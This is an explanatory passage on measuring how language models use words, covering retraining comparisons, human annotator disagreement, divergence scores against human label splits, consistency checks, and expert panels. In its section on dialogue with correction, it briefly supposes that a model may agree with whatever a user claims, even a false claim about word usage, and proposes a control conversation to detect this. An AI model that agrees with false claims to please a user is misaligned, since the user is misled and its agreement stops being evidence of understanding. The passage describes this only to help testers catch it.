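Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the word separates errors from correct steps better, and a lower c means the model uses the word more readily. For one version of OLMo-3, a model whose developers released its intermediate versions, reinforcement learning raised d′ and lowered c.

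The same formulas work for "cup" if a hit is a cup the model calls a cup and a false alarm is anything else it calls a cup. These figures are invented.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After training | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

The retrained model distinguishes cups better, but it also labels almost twice as many other things "cup". A shop that looked only at d′ would miss the increase in false positives.

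To re-test a word, the tester can take the following steps:

1. Give the old and new models the same items and question, and use the same readout. Quigley and Maynard warn that repeated audits must separate changes in the system from changes in the standard or the items. If the shop has started listing mugs as cups, it should score both models under both rules.
2. Run the old model twice to see how much its answers vary by chance. Kou and colleagues did something similar by splitting the original model's uses of "wait" in half and comparing the halves.
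3. Compare the answers item by item. Both models might get 228 of the 240 photographs right, even though nine answers became wrong and nine others became right. If all nine new mistakes are glasses, the boundary of "cup" has probably moved.
4. Ask the new model what the word means. The prompts in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) ask a model for five synonyms of an invented word, or for a description that would produce the same behaviour if someone used it as an instruction. The tester can put such a description in the question in place of "cup" and see whether the model sorts the items in the same way.
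5. Add new items and combinations, since the developer may have trained the new model on the old ones, and repeat any tests with typing errors or synonyms.
6. Repeat any probes. If the old probe fails on the new model, train another before concluding that the information has gone, because training may only have changed how the model stores it.

People should do at least some of the scoring. Kou and colleagues found that using a language model to judge whether other models were revising their work could reverse the trend in the human labels.

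If the word's use has changed and the developer has kept intermediate versions of the model, a tester can find out when the change happened by running the same test on each version. In OLMo-3, "wait" appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of training and about 4 times after the next, whose data included reasoning text. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate to about 12.7. But in 17 of 18 cases where the starting model hardly used the word, it was still rare after reinforcement learning. A tester who finds a new use of a word should therefore check the added training text before concluding that the rewards caused it.

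## Words and questions without an agreed answer

The tableware shop left 40 borderline items out of its score because its staff disagreed about them. Published tests often leave out such items too. If every question has one right answer, a program can mark thousands of replies, and a tester can spot careless annotators by their mistakes on easy questions. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that test makers have systematically excluded ambiguous sentences.

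The questions that remain reveal little about where a word's boundary lies. This may not matter much for "cup", but with words such as "harm" and "fair", people often want advice about the disputed cases. A model could answer every easy question about fairness correctly and still apply "fair" to disputed cases in a way no group of people would recognize.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from ambiguity. "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each of them has a spouse. When Liu and colleagues asked nine people whether this sentence contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple", four said yes and five said no. Once the sentence specified "to each other", all nine saw a contradiction.

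Other disagreements come from missing context. "The soup is hot" may be true if a toddler is about to eat it and false if a waiter is about to serve it. Missing context also limits how often anyone can work out what a speaker meant, as Cheng and Cotterell's bound showed.

A vague word has borderline cases that further information doesn't settle. Two people can agree on a container's width and depth and still disagree about whether it is a cup. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann distinguished vagueness from what he called open texture, the possibility that even a word with a clear use will turn out to have unclear cases that nobody foresaw. He imagined an animal that looked like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life. Our use of "cat" doesn't determine whether the word would still apply. A tester therefore can't list every borderline case in advance.

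People can also dispute the concept itself. Suppose a passer-by breaks a man's rib while giving him chest compressions that save his life. One person says the rescuer did not harm the man, because he would otherwise have died. Another says breaking a rib is a harm, although a justified one. They agree about everything that happened but disagree about what counts as harm. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". Each side in such a dispute has respectable arguments, but the arguments don't end it. Gallie also required both sides to accept some original example of the concept, since otherwise they might just be using one word for two different things.

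A tester can often find the source of a disagreement by supplying what might be missing and asking people again.

| Source | Question | What the tester supplies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Are John and Anna a couple? | One reading, spelled out | People mostly agree |
| Missing context | Is the soup hot? | Who will eat it, and when | People mostly agree |
| Vagueness | Is this wide container a cup? | Exact measurements | People still disagree unless someone sets a boundary |
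| Disputed concept | Did the rescuer harm the man? | All the facts of the case | People still disagree and give reasons |

Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), annotators had trouble imagining a different scenario, so they split over inferences that typically had only one correct label. A model that reproduced this mix of answers would also repeat the annotators' mistakes.

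### How much people disagree

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people read one sentence and judge whether a second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The task tests relations among words, but when people's judgments differ, it is often because they disagree about what a word covers.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, investigated whether such disagreement is just noise. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who rated on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was to be true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If one answer were right and the rest were noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single cluster. Most pairs did, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, and models that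 allowed for extra clusters were generally better at predicting held-out ratings. In one pair with a second cluster, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

Small groups of annotators can give a misleading picture of these cases. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples from three existing tests. For two of the tests, they chose examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of these examples in one test and 32% in the other. In one case, most of the original annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that this didn't follow.

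Chance alone would produce many such reversals. If 60% of people would answer "yes", a random panel of five will have a "no" majority about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a panel of 100. The examples that changed were only about 4% and 5% of the two full tests, so most of the original labels may be sound. But a tester who uses five annotators should treat a three-to-two vote as a sign of disagreement rather than an answer.

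Liu and colleagues tested how much disagreement disappears when people are given the same reading of a sentence. They built a set of 1,645 examples, about a third of which have an ambiguity that affects the right label. They measured agreement among annotators with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree completely. On the ambiguous examples, kappa was 0.12, and it rose to 0.67 when rewritten sentences spelled out each reading. Ambiguity therefore explained much of the disagreement in this set, but they had looked for ambiguous sentences, so we can't infer from this result how often ambiguity causes disagreement elsewhere.

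Adding more context is less reliable. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to compare two words, two sentences containing those words, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but their answers diverged after they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase. But effort alone shouldn't split the ratings into separate clusters, and they also clustered more for sentences than for single words. Because a paragraph can raise new doubts as well as settle old ones, a tester should add the particular fact that seems to be missing.

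### Scoring a model against the human split

Instead of discarding disputed questions, a tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to the answers with the shares of people who chose them. Write pᵢ for the share of people who gave answer i and qᵢ for the model's probability of that answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record each person's answer using a code based on the model's probabilities instead of the true share of people who give each answer. It is 0 if the probabilities match the shares.

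Suppose 60% of people say that the rescuer harmed the man and 40% say that he didn't. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has a divergence of

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.01) ≈ −0.43 + 2.13 = 1.70

The table compares it with three other models.

| Model's probabilities (yes/no) | Score against the majority answer | Divergence from people, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | right | 0 |
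| 99/1 | right | 1.70 |
| 50/50 | tie | 0.03 |
| 40/60 | wrong | 0.12 |

Scoring by the majority answer gives full marks to both the 60/40 model and the 99/1 model, although a user of the 99/1 model would almost never learn that many people disagree. It gives no marks to the 40/60 model, whose probabilities are much closer to the human split than the 99/1 model's are.

Divergence also has a weakness, because the 50/50 model scores well even if it gives the same probabilities to every question. Nie and colleagues found that giving every label an equal probability produced a lower divergence than any model they tested on two of their three sets of examples. Those models are old, but the same can happen with a new one. A tester should therefore include some questions with narrow splits and some with lopsided ones, and report the score that equal probabilities would get.

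The divergence is also infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone chose. Nie and colleagues mainly used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which averages the two sets of probabilities and measures how far each is from that average. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the 99/1 model it is about 0.45. For comparison, they collected another 100 labels from a separate group of people for some examples. The two groups' answers were 0.04 to 0.07 apart, while the best model in each set was more than 0.2 from the human split. So the human splits are fairly stable, and the models' errors were too large to be explained by the choice of annotators.

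The tester also has to decide what counts as the model's split. It could be the probability the model gives to "yes", the share of "yes" answers when the tester asks the question 100 times, or the model's estimate of how many people would say "yes". These can differ. A model might correctly estimate that 60% of people would call the broken rib a harm, yet call it a harm every time someone asks. Users would receive that repeated answer, even though the model's estimate shows knowledge of how people differ. If the replies are open-ended, annotators first have to sort them into categories, and they may also disagree about the sorting.

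### Newer models and human disagreement

Recent models tend to agree least with people on the texts that people themselves disagree about most. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 models with labels from people who had coded texts for research studies. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with a held-out human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or coding rules rather than to errors peculiar to models. That is plausible, although confusing texts could also cause more mistakes of every kind.

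If a tester asks many different models, their answers may be much less varied than people's. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked each of 32 models for one label on 1,000 examples from each of Nie and colleagues' three sets. They calculated the squared error between the models' split and the human one, then worked out how many randomly chosen people would do equally well. For m people, the expected squared error is

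(1 − Σ pᵢ²) / m

If 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no", the expected squared error of a random sample of m people, summed over the two answers, is 0.48/m. If all 32 models answer "yes", their squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is what we would expect from a sample of 1.5 people.

On the three sets of examples, the 32 models did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models' errors tend to go in the same direction. They repeated the test with a different panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each of which at least 50 people had judged for toxicity. This panel did about as well as 1.5 people, so a website that wanted to know how its readers divide over the word "toxic" would learn about as much by asking one or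 two of them.

It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites one study in which simple step-by-step reasoning improved some models' predictions of human disagreement. In another study it cites, long reasoning mainly helped models settle on a final answer and did little to bring their probabilities closer to the split among human answers.

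### Why a matching split is not enough

A model can match the human split exactly without drawing the distinctions that produced it. Suppose people also split 60 to 40 over whether a surgeon harms a patient by cutting her open to remove her appendix. The same 60% say "yes" to both questions because they count any injury as harm, and the other 40% say "no" to both because they count only what leaves someone worse off overall. A model that answered each question separately, with a 60% chance of saying "yes", would match both splits without applying either definition consistently.

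| Answers about the rescuer and the surgeon | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 60% | 36% |
| yes, no | 0% | 24% |
| no, yes | 0% | 24% |
| no, no | 40% | 16% |

On both questions, the model's answers split in the same proportions as people's, so its divergence is zero, but 48% of its pairs of answers are combinations that nobody gave. People's answers follow one of two ideas of harm, and the model's answers don't fit either.

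*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) notes that the share of annotators who choose each label reveals little about why they disagree. In the data it examines, individual annotators also differed in how often they used each label, so some of the variation came from the annotators and not just the examples. A tester can check for patterns like the one in the table by keeping each person's answers together, because percentages alone don't show them.

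### Asking for the possible readings

A tester can ask the model what a disputed sentence might mean and what would decide between the possible meanings. In the rescuer example, a good answer would distinguish "harm" meaning any injury from "harm" meaning leaving someone worse off. The tester then specifies each meaning in a separate new conversation and checks that the model's verdict changes.

Liu and colleagues tried part of this on models available in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to write out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences and the label that would follow from each. Human judges accepted its answer for 32% of the examples, compared with about 90% for readings written by linguists. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second. *Correct-Detect*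 (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B recognized the ambiguity in 0% to 21% of 62 ambiguous examples, depending on the model and the instructions. Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the figures are mainly useful as a record of how models can fail.

Human judges can also be too generous. Liu and colleagues mixed in distractors that they made by translating a sentence into Yorùbá and back. These were close to the original but often not quite faithful, and people accepted 47% of them as possible readings. Models also sometimes added a conclusion to the sentence instead of identifying what was ambiguous. Given a sentence about a man who "ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated it twice, adding once that he therefore follows his dreams and once that he doesn't. This technically separates the two readings, but it doesn't explain that his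 mother may have advised him to follow his dreams. Checking whether a specified reading changes the model's verdict is therefore a better test than asking people whether the readings sound plausible.

A model that passes can distinguish the possible meanings, but passing does not show which one it uses when nobody asks it to choose.

### Consistency across related cases

A tester can also change a case in a way that matters to one side of a dispute. Suppose two sisters inherit equal shares of a house, although one nursed their mother for five years. Some people call this unfair because the nursing went unrewarded, and others call it fair because both are daughters. The first group would lose its objection if the mother had paid a full wage for the nursing, but neither group should change its mind if the house were in a different town.

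A model might call the equal shares unfair because the nursing was unpaid, then give the same verdict when the nursing was paid. In that case, the reason it gave does not explain its use of "unfair". The tester can find this out without deciding who is right about the inheritance. The method can't show that people share the model's idea of fairness, since a model could apply a bizarre standard consistently. People are inconsistent too, so the tester should give some people the same cases before expecting complete consistency from a model.

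### Moore's paradox

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used related cases to test whether models consider what a speaker is doing. They studied the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but asserting it is absurd. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it. If she is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet, it is not absurd for her to add that she doesn't believe it.

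The researchers gave 12 models 200 sentences of this kind, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what the speaker said made sense. They then changed the context so that a teacher had asked the speaker to read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences that already made sense, it rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When the worksheet contained a different sentence from the one the speaker denied believing, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models were therefore mostly responding to what the speaker was doing and not just to the classroom setting.

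In a more contentious context, someone has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but it looks so dangerous that she can't bring herself to believe it. She says, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Zheng and colleagues count this as acceptable, and the models they tested usually did too. They had another language model classify the models' written reasoning. Without any context, 70% of the reasoning texts showed a model rejecting the sentence by applying a rule, such as the rule that a sincere assertion implies belief. This fell to 11% in cases like the walkway and to 6% when the speaker was reading aloud. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception, rejecting the sentence by applying the rule in 52% of its reasoning texts for cases like the walkway.

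Whether Haiku was wrong depends on when people may assert something, which philosophers haven't settled. The researchers' answer follows from the view that people may assert what their evidence justifies. On another view, people may assert only what they believe, so the woman on the walkway shouldn't say it is safe. When Zheng and colleagues asked the models what the speaker would be likely to say in various situations, the answers from Haiku and most of the other models fitted this second view better. Haiku's rejections therefore differ from the researchers' answer but follow a recognized standard.

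The researchers also found a conflict that doesn't depend on which view is right. Several models treated the sentence as one that a person in the walkway situation would not say. But when given the sentence and asked what situation the speaker might be in, the same models counted the walkway situation as possible. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models judge such sentences by recalling facts about the paradox rather than reasoning about the speaker. This is plausible, but a listener who hears an odd sentence may also settle for the least unlikely explanation of it. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer.

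### Dialogue with correction

People often settle on a meaning by talking. A hospital manager could tell a model that in the hospital's reports "harm" covers any injury, even if the treatment that caused it saved the patient's life. She could then ask about new cases in the same conversation. If the model is using her definition, it should count a surgeon's cut and a bruise from a blood test as harm, but not a delay that left the patient uninjured.

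The manager needs a control because a model may agree with whatever she says. In a separate conversation, she could claim that most people use "harm" only for injuries to the left side of the body. A model should be willing to follow an unusual definition for the hospital's reports, but it shouldn't accept this false claim about how people speak. If it agrees with her in both conversations, its agreement is poor evidence that it understands how people use the word.

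A successful dialogue shows that the manager and the model can agree on how to use "harm" for a particular task. It provides little evidence about what the word picked out for the model before she corrected it, since a model can readily adopt a new definition. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, GPT-6 Astra applied invented definitions almost perfectly, even when they gave common words new meanings. The agreement may also be temporary, because a language model doesn't keep its hidden states from one conversation to the next. To get the same use of "harm" in a later conversation, the manager has to include the definition again and check that it still works.

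### Expert panels

For some words, it makes sense to ask experts. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. A court can decide whether it covers skates, and a model that advises visitors should then follow the court. Physicians can say how likely chest compressions are to break a rib. Their training gives them less authority over whether a rib broken in saving someone's life counts as harm, since patients may reasonably disagree. On that question, a panel of physicians can only establish how physicians use the word "harm".

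Experts can also disagree about a technical term they introduced for testing. Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Researchers have long used coreference to test whether computer systems understand language. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that popular tests use competing definitions of coreference and rank models in different orders. For example, in the general statements "Elms grow tall. They can live for centuries", one annotator might link "they" to "elms", while another might link only expressions that refer to particular trees. A model that follows one rule would lose marks on a test that uses the other, even if it understood both sentences.

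Porada also found that recent language models do well on the standard tests but often fail when the context changes slightly in ways that shouldn't confuse a person. A high score on one such test is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to work out what expressions refer to. The evidence is stronger if the model also does well on tests that use other definitions and after small changes to the text.

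Disputed words need a separate panel for each group that may use them differently. A hospital could ask physicians and patients separately whether each of the same 200 incidents involved harm, and have each person record a reason and any doubts. If the model agreed with the physicians' majority on 90% of the incidents and with the patients' majority on 65%, the hospital would know that the model's use of "harm" is closer to the physicians'. A single mixed panel could hide that difference, and its majority would depend partly on how many people from each group the hospital had invited.
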